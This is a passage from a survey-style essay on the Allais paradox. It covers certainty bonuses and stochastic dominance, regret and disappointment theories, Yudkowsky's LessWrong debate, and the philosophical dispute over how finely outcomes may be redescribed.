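The bonus disappears at the slightest risk, whereas Allais spoke of security in the *neighbourhood* of certainty. Theories that weight probabilities unevenly usually make the change gradual. Diecidue and colleagues defend the jump on psychological grounds, arguing that even a tiny risk turns a sure thing into a gamble, which people feel differently about and evaluate differently. Andreoni and Sprenger (2009), in *Certain and Uncertain Utility*, compare the jump to a standard model of impatience, in which people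 give special weight to the present and discount all later dates at a steady rate.

### Turning down a gamble that cannot pay less

Now offer the same agent a choice between $1 million for sure and a coin toss that pays $1 million on tails and $1.1 million on heads. The sure million is worth 4.62. The coin toss is risky, so its value comes from u:

½ · u($1 million) + ½ · u($1.1 million) = ½ · 4.38 + ½ · 4.47 ≈ 4.43.

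The agent takes the sure million, although the coin toss cannot pay less and may pay $100,000 more. It would even take a sure $830,000 over the coin toss, and so get at least $170,000 less than the toss would have paid. It would choose the toss over the sure million only if heads paid more than about $1.63 million.

These choices violate stochastic dominance. A sure million is the same as a coin toss that pays a million on either side, and raising one of the prizes should not make the toss worse. Allais also accepted this rule, as one of his three conditions of rationality.

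The bonus also fails to capture the reason people give for choosing A, which is the 1% chance of getting nothing in B. Without that chance, B would pay $5 million with probability 10% and $1 million otherwise. This improved B is worth 0.90 · 4.38 + 0.10 · 5.91, or about 4.54, and the agent still prefers the sure million, even though the improved B never pays less.

Making the reduction smaller than 5% does not solve the problem, because Diecidue and colleagues proved that no bonus is small enough to avoid it. With a reduction of 3%, for example, the agent would still choose A and D and would accept the improved B, but it would turn down a similar offer with an 8% chance of $5 million instead of 10%.

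The proof is short. Let x be an outcome with a positive bonus, so that v(x) is greater than u(x), and let y be a better outcome. Consider a lottery that gives y with some small probability p and otherwise gives x. It can't turn out worse than x, so stochastic dominance requires the agent to like it at least as much as x for sure. The lottery is risky, so its value is

p·u(y) + (1 − p)·u(x) = u(x) + p·[u(y) − u(x)].

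As p shrinks towards zero, this value falls towards u(x), which is less than v(x). At some point, therefore, it drops below v(x), and the agent prefers the sure x. That happens whenever p is less than

[v(x) − u(x)] / [u(y) − u(x)].

A smaller bonus lowers this threshold, but only a bonus of zero brings it to zero. In the example with the 5% reduction, the agent turns down a chance of up to about 15% of getting $5 million instead of $1 million. The traveller turns down a 39% chance of Cardiff, the favourite destination, even though the only other outcome is the same week in Bangkok.

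A negative bonus, where v(x) is less than u(x), causes the opposite trouble. The agent will give up a sure x for a gamble that offers x with a small enough chance of something worse, just to be gambling. Diecidue and colleagues give the example of roulette players, who sometimes bet the same stake on odd and on even at once. The two bets cancel out unless the ball lands on zero, when the player loses both. Suppose a sure gain or loss of x is worth x to the player, and the same gain or loss in a gamble is worth x + 1. With a stake of X on each side, the double bet is worth 1 − 2X/37, so the player prefers it to not betting, which is worth 0, as long as X is under 18.5.

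The proof for a positive bonus requires an outcome better than x, so it does not apply when x is the best outcome. But a bonus on the best outcome changes no choices, because that outcome already beats every lottery that could yield something worse. Likewise, a negative bonus on the worst outcome changes no choices. Within this model, then, an agent respects stochastic dominance if and only if it maximises ordinary expected utility. Replacing expected u with one of the better-known rules that weight probabilities smoothly doesn't prevent violations of dominance, since the proof requires only that a tiny chance of y makes a tiny difference to the lottery's value.

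One can resist the theorem by denying that "better" means the same thing inside and outside a gamble. In a study by Bleichrodt and Pinto that Diecidue and colleagues describe, participants preferred death to a severely impaired life after a stroke. But when each outcome had a probability of 25%, with a 75% chance of full recovery, they preferred the risk of impairment to the risk of death. For people with such preferences, there is no natural way to define stochastic dominance. This objection is little help with the Allais pattern, because more money is better than less both inside and outside a gamble.

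### Contracts, plans and mountaineers

Diecidue and colleagues regard their model mainly as a description of behaviour, but they also give cases in which a bonus for certainty makes sense. Someone may be able to collect a sure sum at once, while a gamble requires a contract that settles who gets what in each event. Someone else may want to make plans and then stop thinking about the matter, and prefer to ignore small uncertain gains. It can then be reasonable to turn down a gamble even if all its listed prizes are at least as good as the sure thing.

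For large prizes, however, the costs would have to be enormous. In the example with the 5% reduction, exposing $1 million to any risk is as bad as losing about $208,000 of it. Even the smallest bonus that produces the Allais pattern with this logarithmic function is worth over $100,000. An agent whose utility function already made A and B nearly equal would need a much smaller bonus, so paperwork might explain some people's choices. But the agent actually pays a legal fee. Once the fee is subtracted from the gamble's prizes, the coin toss can leave the agent worse off than a sure million, and turning it down no longer violates stochastic dominance.

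Le Menestrel takes up Harsanyi's distinction and treats every option as a process together with its consequences. He begins with Marschak's 1950 example of mountaineers who prefer a 95% chance of survival to either 80% or 100%, because they enjoy the danger. Marschak called this irrational. Le Menestrel replies that the climber is choosing a way of climbing as well as a chance of survival. In his model, an agent ranks consequences by ordinary expected utility and ranks processes separately. The main requirement is that if one option is better in both respects, the agent chooses it. Someone who takes D over C, where both options are gambles, must then rank the consequences of B above those of A, so taking A over B reveals a dislike of gambling.

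This keeps independence for consequences and gives a sensible account of the climber. But the agent can still take a sure $830,000 over a coin toss that pays at least $1 million, because the model sets no limit on how much the agent may give up to avoid gambling. Le Menestrel explains why someone might make a dominated choice but doesn't show how much certainty is worth.

### Keeping dominance and losing transitivity

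Perhaps nobody would turn down the coin toss. Bleichrodt and Schmidt (2002), in *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect*, cite evidence that people rarely choose a dominated option when the dominance is obvious. It is obvious whenever every prize in a gamble is at least as good as the sure alternative, and those are exactly the cases in which the two-function model predicts violations of dominance.

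A simple repair is to let the agent check for dominance first and use the model only if it finds none. The agent then prefers the coin toss between $1 million and $1.1 million to A, the sure million. But it still prefers A to B, and B, worth 4.49, to the coin toss, worth 4.43. These preferences form a cycle, so the repair restores dominance but violates transitivity.

Bleichrodt and Schmidt build a more systematic theory along these lines. If either option is sure, the agent evaluates both by expected v. If both are risky, it evaluates both by expected u. Stochastic dominance now holds as long as u and v rank the outcomes in the same order, because every comparison uses a single utility function. The functions from the earlier example no longer produce the Allais pattern, since multiplying every utility by 0.95 doesn't change how an agent ranks options. To produce it, the agent must be more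 cautious when a sure option is present, which means that v must bend more sharply than u. If winning nothing is worth 0 and $1 million is worth 1 on both scales, the pattern returns when $5 million is worth 1.05 under v and 1.5 under u. Then A beats B by 1 to 0.995, and D beats C by 0.15 to 0.11.

Cycles appear here too. Bleichrodt and Schmidt give an example in which u(x) = x and v(x) is the square root of x:

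- P is an even chance of 100 or nothing, and Q is an even chance of 81 or 9. Both are risky, so the agent uses u and prefers P, by 50 to 45.
- Between Q and a sure 30, the agent uses v and prefers Q, by 6 to about 5.5.
- Between a sure 30 and P, it uses v again and prefers the 30, by about 5.5 to 5.

Adjusting the functions can't remove every cycle without also removing the special treatment of certainty. Bleichrodt and Schmidt assume that for every lottery there is a sure outcome the agent finds equally good. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must rank any two lotteries in the same order as their sure equivalents, which is the order given by expected v. But it compares the lotteries directly by expected u, so the two functions must rank all lotteries identically. This is possible only if u and v differ at most in their zero and unit, and then the agent is an ordinary expected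 utility maximiser.

Some theorists, including the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, have argued that intransitive preferences can be rational. Bleichrodt and Schmidt don't rely on this argument, and they cite MacCrimmon's finding that people want to correct their intransitive choices once someone points them out. Allais also couldn't have used their theory to defend the prudent person, because his first requirement of a rational agent was that it be able to rank its options.

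## Can regret, disappointment and peace of mind be part of the outcome?

A certainty bonus belongs to an option as a whole, which is why it leads an agent to turn down a gamble that cannot pay less than the sure gain. The value of certainty could instead be counted in the outcomes. If someone turns down a sure million, wins nothing and feels terrible about it, that feeling is part of the outcome. David Bell explored this idea in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), where he suggested that expected utility theory may appear to fail only because outcomes are described in terms of money alone.

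In the urn version of the Allais problem, the redescription changes a single cell:

| Option | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing, with regret | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The sure-thing principle connects the two choices only if replacing the last column turns A into C and B into D. It did before the relabelling, but B and D now also differ on ball 1, so the principle doesn't apply and someone who takes A and D doesn't violate it. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) traces this answer to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who described it in 1968 without endorsing it and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Relabelling clearly needs some limit, because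 without one no choice would ever violate any axiom.

How strong a feeling must be to make A the better choice depends on which outcome it is attached to. If the utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.5 for $5 million, then before we count any feelings, A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.04. Peace of mind comes with A for certain, so it makes A better if it adds more than 0.04. Regret comes with B on only one ball in a hundred, so it has to subtract more than 4 to make A better, which is four times the difference in utility between $1 million and nothing.

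The two feelings also lead to different choices elsewhere. If B is replaced by a coin toss between $1 million and $1.1 million, someone who dreads winning nothing will accept the toss, because winning nothing is impossible. Someone who prizes peace of mind may still take the sure million, just like the agent with the certainty bonus. That no longer counts as choosing a worse prize, since $1 million with anxiety may be worse than $1 million without it, though it is hard to see why this toss would make anyone anxious.

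### Regret, ball by ball

The redescribed table leaves out some of the regret. If one of balls 2 to 11 comes up, a person who took A has missed $5 million, and so has a person who took C. Bell and, independently, Loomes and Sugden published theories in 1982 that count regret wherever it occurs. In both, the value of getting x when the other option would have given y has the form

u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)).

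Here u measures how good a result is on its own. R is zero when the two results are equally good, negative when the agent has missed something better (regret), and positive or zero when the agent has done better than it might have (rejoicing). The agent works out this value for every state, multiplies it by the state's probability and adds up the products.

For an example, ignore rejoicing and let regret cost three times the square of the shortfall. Let u($5 million) be 1.2, since at 1.5 this much regret would not be enough to make anyone choose A. Without regret, the agent would take B over A, by 1.01 to 1, and D over C, by 0.12 to 0.11. With regret, the values are:

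- A: 1 − 0.10 · 3 · 0.2² = 0.988
- B: 1.01 − 0.01 · 3 · 1² = 0.980
- C: 0.11 − 0.10 · 3 · 0.2² = 0.098
- D: 0.12 − 0.01 · 3 · 1² = 0.090

Regret leads the agent to prefer A to B, but it also leads the agent to prefer C to D. On balls 1 to 11, C pays the same as A and D pays the same as B, so the regrets are the same. On the other balls, the agent has nothing to regret in either pair.

Baccelli and Mongin make the point with a simpler rule, minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is u($5 million) − u($1 million) for both A and C, and u($1 million) − u(nothing) for both B and D. The first difference is smaller for a very prudent agent, who therefore takes A and C. They observe that any theory that compares the options state by state will treat the two choices alike.

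Loomes and Sugden nevertheless obtained the Allais pattern by assuming that each option has its own independent draw. If C and D have separate urns, there is an 8.9% chance that C pays nothing and D would have paid $5 million, which can't happen with a shared urn. The choice between A and B is unaffected, because A pays $1 million whatever is drawn.

| Draws | A | B | C | D | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
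| One shared urn | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.098 | 0.090 | A, C |
| Separate urns | 0.988 | 0.980 | −0.276 | −0.177 | A, D |

This explains the pattern differently from the redescribed table. In that table, D is attractive because losing on it brings no regret. With separate urns, D brings about ten times as much regret as before, but the agent chooses it because C brings even more.

The redescribed table relies on the idea that someone who takes D and loses would probably have lost anyway. This holds only if the person doesn't find out which ball came up. D pays nothing on ninety of the balls, and C would have paid on only one of those, ball 1. Someone who sees that ball 1 came up knows that C would have paid, and can no longer use the excuse that they would probably have lost anyway. A commenter on *The Allais Paradox and the Dilemma of Utility vs. Certainty*, a 2011 LessWrong post, proposed removing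 the excuse in this way.

Keeping the number secret is enough only if regret shrinks faster than the chance of having missed out. If it shrank in proportion, a ninetieth of the regret on each of ninety balls would add up to the full regret on one. The squared formula makes regret shrink fast enough when applied to the amount the agent should expect to have missed, given its own prize. An agent who never sees the ball then takes A over B, by about 1.00 to 0.98, and D over C, by about 0.12 to 0.11, even with a shared urn.

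That is probably closer to how people imagine Allais's problem, in which nobody tells them what the rejected option would have paid. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, found that such feedback affects attitudes to both risk and regret. Regret aversion was predominant in their experiment, but participants did not show the attitudes to risk that regret theory predicts.

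Regret also has a price in consistency. Suppose a die decides between three options, with these utilities:

| Option | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing X over Y risks two small regrets, while choosing Y over X risks one large regret. Under the squared formula, the large regret is worse than the two small ones together, so the agent prefers X to Y. For the same reason it prefers Y to Z, and Z to X, although all three options offer the same chances of the same prizes. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, acknowledge that this raises the question of how such an agent chooses when all three are available.

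### Disappointment

Regret compares the result with what another option would have given. Disappointment compares it with what the same option might have given if the draw had gone differently, so it doesn't depend on the other options and can't produce cycles of this kind. The three well-known versions of disappointment theory differ mainly in what the agent compares its result with.

In a theory that Bell published in 1985, which Baccelli and Mongin use in simplified form, a prize x is worth u(x) − d(E − x). E is the lottery's average payout, and d is the disappointment at falling short of it. Loomes and Sugden's theory of 1986 uses expected utility as the yardstick instead, so that a prize is worth u(x) + D(u(x) − U), where U is the lottery's expected utility and D is negative for a shortfall. In Faruk Gul's theory of 1991, the yardstick is the value of the lottery itself, V, with disappointment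 already included:

V = U − β · (the sum of p · [V − u(x)] over all prizes x for which u(x) is below V).

The number β sets how much extra weight the agent gives to disappointing prizes.

By Bell's formula, winning nothing falls $1.39 million short of the average in B but only $500,000 short in D. So "nothing" is worse in B than in D, as in the redescribed table. Baccelli and Mongin judge each option by its worst result and conclude that the agent takes A and D. Only the choice of A follows from their figures. Winning nothing in C falls just $110,000 short of the average, which is less disappointing than the $500,000 shortfall in D, so an agent who looks only at the worst result takes C.

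The Allais pattern does appear if the agent averages over all the balls. Go back to a utility of 1.5 for $5 million, and use Loomes and Sugden's version with every unit of shortfall costing one further unit:

- A: 1, with no disappointment
- B: 1.04 − (0.01 · 1.04 + 0.89 · 0.04) = 0.994
- C: 0.11 − 0.89 · 0.11 = 0.012
- D: 0.15 − 0.90 · 0.15 = 0.015

Gul's formula with β = 5 also gives A and D, with values of 1, 0.990, 0.020 and 0.027.

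The figures for C and D are the same as those for the agent who squares its chances, because when a lottery offers a single prize with probability p and otherwise nothing, subtracting the disappointment leaves p² times the prize's utility. The two agents therefore make the same choices among all such lotteries, although one feels disappointment and the other may feel nothing.

Disappointment also avoids the main defect of the certainty bonus. It fades gradually as the possible shortfall gets smaller or less likely, with no jump at certainty, so this agent accepts the coin toss between $1 million and $1.1 million. The agent never violates stochastic dominance, provided that the penalty for each unit of shortfall is at most one further unit. With a larger penalty, a slim chance of a prize would be worse than no chance. For the utilities used here, any penalty between about 0.87 and 1 produces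 the Allais pattern and respects dominance.

### Applying the principle to the richer outcomes

Baccelli and Mongin present these results as a dilemma. A developed theory of regret keeps the sure-thing principle but doesn't produce the Allais pattern, and a theory of disappointment produces the pattern but violates the principle. They conclude that redescription fails in Allais's case.

But disappointment violates the sure-thing principle as applied to amounts of money. Suppose we apply the principle instead to outcomes that record both the prize and what the agent could expect from the lottery, such as "nothing, after an average of $1.39 million". In Bell's theory and in Loomes and Sugden's, each of these richer outcomes has a fixed utility, and the value of an option is the average of those utilities. The agent is therefore maximising expected utility over the richer outcomes, so it can't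 violate the sure-thing principle as applied to them. A and B no longer give the same outcome on balls 12 to 100, because $1 million equals A's average but is less than B's.

With a shared urn, including regret in the description of the outcomes makes no difference. On balls 12 to 100 (the last column), A and B both give "a million, and the other option would have paid a million", while C and D both give "nothing, and the other option would have paid nothing". The outcomes on balls 1 to 11 are the same in both pairs. The sure-thing principle therefore still rules out choosing both A and D. With separate urns, or with an agent who never sees the ball, there is no matching column, and choosing both becomes permissible.

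So the dilemma holds for regret when the agent knows what it missed, but not for disappointment. Baccelli and Mongin have a different complaint that still stands, which is that the rescue is trivial. The disappointed agent obeys the sure-thing principle only because the principle never applies to its choices. Baccelli and Mongin want the principle, together with the choice of A, to require the choice of D. In the redescribed problem it doesn't, so a person could choose A and C, or B and D, without violating the principle.

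If B and D really do leave a loser in different situations, we shouldn't expect a principle of consistency to make the choice between A and B settle the choice between C and D. The triviality is still a problem, though, because it undermines the usual way of measuring utility. To find the utility of "a million with peace of mind", we would need to offer it as a prize in a lottery, say with a 50% chance. But peace of mind comes from not being in a lottery. Likewise, nobody can receive "nothing, after an average of $1.39 million" for sure. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent can rank all lotteries over the outcomes, including these impossible ones. We can still write down an expected utility formula for the richer outcomes, but the agent's feasible choices may not determine the utilities in it.

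### Caring about what might have happened

So far, comparing an outcome with what might have been has mattered because the comparison hurts the person who makes it. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) describes a case where it matters for another reason. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need and equal claims. Whoever doesn't get it will die. Most people think it better to toss a coin than to just give the kidney to one of them, because the patient who dies will at least have had a chance. The coin toss can't be for the sake of that patient's feelings afterwards.

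The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of case in 1967. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", expected utility theory can't accommodate a preference for tossing a coin, since the average of two numbers is never greater than both. Bradley and Stefánsson's solution is to evaluate what happens together with what would have happened. For example, Bob getting the kidney might be worth 1 if he would have got it however the coin landed, and 1.1 if Ann would have got it on tails. With the same values for Ann, the coin toss is worth ½ · 1.1 + ½ · 1.1 = 1.1, and giving the kidney directly to either patient is worth 1.

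Bradley and Stefánsson build this into a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. They treat the Allais preference the same way. Winning nothing after a risky choice is worse if the other choice would have guaranteed a win. They explain this preference by regret, which they call a bad feeling, but their formula doesn't include any feeling. A trustee might think it worse to lose a child's inheritance when the money could have been perfectly safe, whether or not the trustee would feel regret.

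They think this improves on labels such as "with regret" or "fair", because it ties the value to a fact about the options. It also bears on Samuelson's argument that prizes which exclude one another can't affect each other's value. Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish two ideas in that argument. The first is that only what actually happens matters. The second, which is the idea behind the sure-thing principle, is that the value of what would happen in one state doesn't depend on what would happen in another. An agent can accept the second and reject the first. For example, after the coin lands heads, it might still care which patient would have got the kidney on tails, but value that possibility in the same way whatever happens on heads. Samuelson's remark about mutually exclusive events supports the first idea, so it doesn't establish the sure-thing principle by itself.

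Their further claim, that rationality doesn't require expected utility maximisation at all, depends on a more questionable step. They show that if the theory covered all propositions about what would happen, an agent would have to treat such propositions as probabilistically independent of one another. That is absurd, because if a prize is in exactly one of two boxes, learning that you would find it in the left box tells you that you would not find it in the right. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory covers only lotteries with given probabilities, and an agent can obey it there without treating the propositions about the boxes as independent. The kidney case is the better objection because it requires only a coin and two outcomes.

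### Twenty-four thousand lives

In January 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, started a long argument about these questions with a blog post called *The Allais Paradox*, now on LessWrong. It used smaller sums than Allais had:

- 1A: $24,000 for sure.
- 1B: a 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing.

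Yudkowsky called it inconsistent to choose 1A and 2B, and described how to take money from anyone who does. A commenter, Brownbat, replied that the algebra left something out. If certainty has a value of its own, the first preference should read

U($24,000) + U(Certainty) > 33/34 · U($27,000) + 1/34 · U($0),

and this no longer contradicts the second preference.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Zut Allais!*, answered the next day that utilities belong to outcomes: "You cannot feed a probability of 1 into a utility function." This is right if "certainty" means the probability, and adding a term for it would bring back the certainty bonus. But another commenter, Nick Tarleton, suggested that Brownbat had meant the *feeling* of certainty, and Brownbat protested that certainty seemed to be a state of the world like any other. A feeling can be part of an outcome, so the objection about probabilities doesn't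 exclude it.

Yudkowsky's second reply was to ask what the feeling is worth. If the dollars are replaced with lives, 1A saves 24,000 people and 1B has a 33/34 chance of saving 27,000. If every life counts equally, 1B saves 26,206 people on average, or 2,206 more than 1A. To justify choosing 1A, the decision-maker's sense of certainty would have to be worth more than 2,206 lives. (Brownbat had put the threshold at 1/34 of U($27,000), which would be only about 794 lives.) If the feeling is regret instead, it occurs only in the one case in 34 when the gamble fails, so it would have to be as bad as more than 75,000 deaths, nearly three times the number of lives the gamble could save.

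One can avoid these figures by denying that every life counts equally. If each of the last 3,000 people counts for less than about a quarter as much as each of the first 24,000, 1A comes out ahead even when no feelings are counted. Such a discount seems hard to defend, and it wouldn't justify the Allais pattern anyway, since it would also favour 2A over 2B.

The lives example works so well because the person who has the feeling is different from the people who bear the consequences. When the prize is your own money, you may be willing to pay $2,206 for your own peace of mind, and that isn't obviously irrational. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, recalls David Hume's view that a feeling can't be unreasonable unless it rests on a false judgement. When strangers' lives are at stake, your feelings still count for something, but they hardly justify thousands of deaths.

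Hume's exception may apply to some regret. One commenter on Yudkowsky's first post argued that people who know they chose correctly shouldn't feel stressed when they lose. Wishing the draw had gone differently involves no error, but self-reproach includes the judgement that the choice was a mistake. If the only thing wrong with 1B is that you would blame yourself for choosing it, that judgement is false. The self-reproach would still hurt, so it may be sensible to avoid it by taking 1A, but you also have a reason to work on the feeling.

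As Brownbat noticed, if people prefer the sure option however large the amounts become, the value of certainty also has to grow without limit. With linear values, it must always exceed about 9% of the guaranteed amount, which is 2.2 million lives when 24 million are guaranteed. It's hard to believe that anyone's sense of reassurance grows a thousandfold when the number of lives does.

None of this counts against valuing certainty for its practical effects, which several commenters emphasised. Preparing for several possible outcomes takes time and resources. A relief agency that knows it will save 24,000 people in one place can commit its spare doctors elsewhere immediately. If that saves another 3,000 people, 1A is the better option on an ordinary expected utility calculation that includes them. Planning gives less reason to choose 2A, since neither option in the second pair lets the agency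 commit its doctors in advance.

Distrust can have the same effect. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that any random draw is rigged against you, but that a guaranteed payment is safe. Then 1B is worth only about 23,600 on average, so you take 1A. Both options in the second pair depend on a draw, so distrust lowers their expected values by the same proportion and 2B stays ahead. An agent with these beliefs maximises expected utility by choosing 1A and 2B, and feelings play no part in the choice. But this is no longer the problem Yudkowsky described, in which the stated chances are the real ones.

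Someone might also hold, like the trustee, the moral view that it is worse to lose lives one could certainly have saved. Yudkowsky's point about warm feelings doesn't apply to that view, but whatever makes failure worse after turning down 1A must still outweigh 75,000 deaths to justify choosing 1A. The kidney lottery avoids this difficulty because one patient survives whether or not the coin is tossed.

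## Which differences between outcomes may a utility function recognise?

Regret, peace of mind and the fairness of a coin toss can all reconcile a choice with the axioms, provided that two outcomes with the same prize may count as different. Some decision theorists worry that this makes the axioms too easy to satisfy. Amos Tversky objected in 1975 that anyone free to interpret the outcomes can always make them satisfy the axioms, which leaves the theory "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints", since it cannot be used to predict choices or to criticise them. Baccelli and Mongin quote this alongside Raiffa's complaint about the two zeros and MacCrimmon and Larsson's 1979 remark that theorists must strike a balance between redefining outcomes and "letting a violation stand".

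In the Allais options, a small redefinition of the outcomes can be enough to fit a pattern of choices to the theory. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, the regret of losing in B had to subtract more than 4 to produce the Allais pattern. Someone with the opposite pattern gambles when a sure million is available (B) and plays safe when it isn't (C). It is hard to think of a reason for this combination. But if "nothing, from option D" is just 0.05 worse than any other nothing, D is worth 0.15 − 0.90 · 0.05 = 0.105, slightly less than C's 0.11, and the agent maximises expected utility by choosing B and C. So if any difference may count, the theory permits both patterns, and the one that is hard to find a reason for needs the smaller adjustment.

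### Two ways out of a cycle

Relabelling can also remove cycles, which are usually the plainest case of inconsistency. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we split Fiat in two, his preferences run in a straight line:

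Fiat instead of Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat instead of Volkswagen.

The method works for any options, not just shares. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can put "A instead of B" at the top of the list and "A instead of C" at the bottom.

Sometimes it seems right to split one outcome into two. The philosopher John Broome imagined a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. Turning down the mountains for Rome seems cultured to him. Maurice can split "home" into "home" and "home, as a coward", and most people will find his preferences reasonable.

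Formally, Maurice and Herb have done the same thing, but a good limit on redescription would allow Maurice's distinction and reject Herb's. We could then apply that limit to "nothing, with regret" and to "a million, held as a certainty".

### Differences that give a reason

Broome proposed in 1991 that we should treat two outcomes as different exactly when some difference between them gives a rational person grounds to prefer one. He thinks this depends on whether the difference makes an outcome better or worse. Maurice may therefore distinguish a cowardly weekend at home from an ordinary one if the cowardice makes it worse. Herb may not distinguish between outcomes in which he holds Fiat by which share he turned down, because he wants only a high return and the name of the other share doesn't affect what Fiat pays.

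Filipović shows that it isn't simple to decide whether regret passes too, though it seems to, since losing and feeling wretched is worse than just losing. Suppose Maurice doesn't mind being a coward, but knows that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse in the relevant sense, we must decide whether Maurice may reasonably let it count, which is the question we were supposed to answer by using the principle. If silliness and regret count, perhaps Herb's hatred of buying Fiat should too. If the purchase would make him miserable, he has a reason to avoid it, but then a high return isn't all he wants.

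Certainty is a harder case. Suppose two people each have a million, the same plans and the same calm. One received the money outright, and the other won it in a draw with a 99% chance of success, without worrying about losing. If there is no reason to prefer the first person's position, then "a million, held as a certainty" is not a separate outcome under Broome's principle, though "a million, with peace of mind" may still be one.

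Gustafsson (2022) states the limit the other way round in *Money-Pump Arguments*, counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Broome described his test in nearly the same terms, so the two tests should give the same results unless they assume different views of what rationality requires.

Gustafsson is strict about which differences count. He considers someone who dislikes, for its own sake, paying for something they could earlier have kept for free. By the last choice the free option is gone, so he treats it as a sunk cost that a rational person will ignore. By the same reasoning, "nothing, when I could have had a sure million" would not count as a separate outcome, but "nothing, and a miserable evening" still could. Gustafsson also uses a money pump to argue that the Allais choices are irrational, but it treats every $0 as the same outcome,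 so the argument doesn't apply to someone whose misery would be real, unless rationality requires indifference to misery.

Under both versions, some preferences are irrational in themselves, even if they don't clash with the agent's other preferences. This abandons the Humean idea, common in decision theory, that rationality requires only consistency. It also means that the axioms alone can't settle Allais's problem. Filipović points out that we would need a further theory of which differences matter, and that what it implies would often depend on context. For example, what counts as cowardly differs between cultures.

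### Differences the agent cares about

A principle based on good reasons may also excuse people who did not act on those reasons. The philosopher James Dreier pointed out in 1996 that a preference that could excuse a choice may not be the one that motivated it, in which case the apparent violation "might be a real violation". Suppose two people choose A and D. One of them dreads losing after turning down a sure million. The other never thought about regret and treated 10% and 11% as more or less the same. Adding "with regret" to the table describes the first person's preferences but attributes to the second preferences they did not have. Savage, who came to see one of his own answers as an error, seems closer to the second.

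Lara Buchak has turned Dreier's view into a principle that outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them. She finds a similar principle in Philip Pettit's work, on which outcomes are different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid. Both principles allow regret to count for anyone who minds it, and both allow certainty itself to count. Suppose someone would rather receive a million outright than win it in a 99% draw, even with the same feelings and plans. Under the first principle, the preference is enough to make these different outcomes, and the person needn't justify it. Pettit's principle also requires a property that the agent wants, such as security. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this adds much, because we would identify the property by asking what explains the preference.

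If these principles are to rule anything out, we need evidence of the preference other than the choice it is meant to explain. That can be difficult, because some of these preferences could never show up in a choice. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home, when the only alternative is Rome", since mountaineering would then be an alternative. Dreier thinks Maurice can still use his imagination. If, setting cowardice aside, he would rather be at home than on a mountain, his preferences are consistent. If he would still rather climb, they form a genuine cycle.

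We could ask someone who chose A over B a similar question. If a pill would spare you all regret should B pay nothing, would you choose B? Anyone who would still choose A has some other reason, so adding "with regret" to the outcome doesn't fully explain the choice.

Filipović objects that Herb can pass Dreier's test too. Herb may sincerely prefer "Fiat, when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and his other imaginary preferences may fit just as well. The problem is that the agent's interests determine first which outcomes are different and then how they rank, so the two steps are unlikely to conflict.

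Baccelli and Mongin think the test of actual preferences is still the best of the three in Buchak's list, which doesn't include Gustafsson's. But they expect it to be hard to use on Allais's problem. The agent has to recognise the theorist's distinction and rank the two outcomes as the theorist supposes. People who say they would have regretted choosing B haven't told us which cells of the table should change, and they may find it strange to be asked whether getting nothing when ball 1 is drawn is the same outcome in B as in D.

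### A theory without limits

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, argues that a utility function should be allowed to recognise any difference between outcomes. Schwarz says philosophers use expected utility theory as a general account of how to promote one's goals, whatever they are, given one's information. The utility function represents everything the agent ultimately cares about, which may include safety, politeness or the excitement of a gamble. An agent could even have the single goal of behaving exactly as it does. The theory therefore excludes no behaviour, and Schwarz thinks this is right, because the theory is meant to link goals to actions, not to evaluate the goals.

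Economists, by contrast, want to derive regularities such as the law of demand. They can do so if people assign utilities to material goods regardless of how they get them. But people do care how they get them, so the Allais choices are a real counterexample to that theory. Schwarz concludes that the dispute is largely verbal, since the two groups mean different things by "utility".

Schwarz also argues against Broome and Gustafsson. Suppose that rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x anyway, chooses it whenever she can, and would pay to get it. Under Broome and Gustafsson's principles, her utility function must assign x and y the same value, so she violates expected utility theory by choosing what she wants. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that she does exactly what she should, given her desire, and that the desire is irrational. On this view,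 someone who values certainty for its own sake may have an irrational desire, but she is right to choose A given that desire.

Baccelli and Mongin call redescription unsystematic. Schwarz replies that anyone applying the theory has to specify what an outcome is, and that there is no special reason to start with money. A natural and quite systematic choice is to define an outcome as everything that would be true if the agent took the option.

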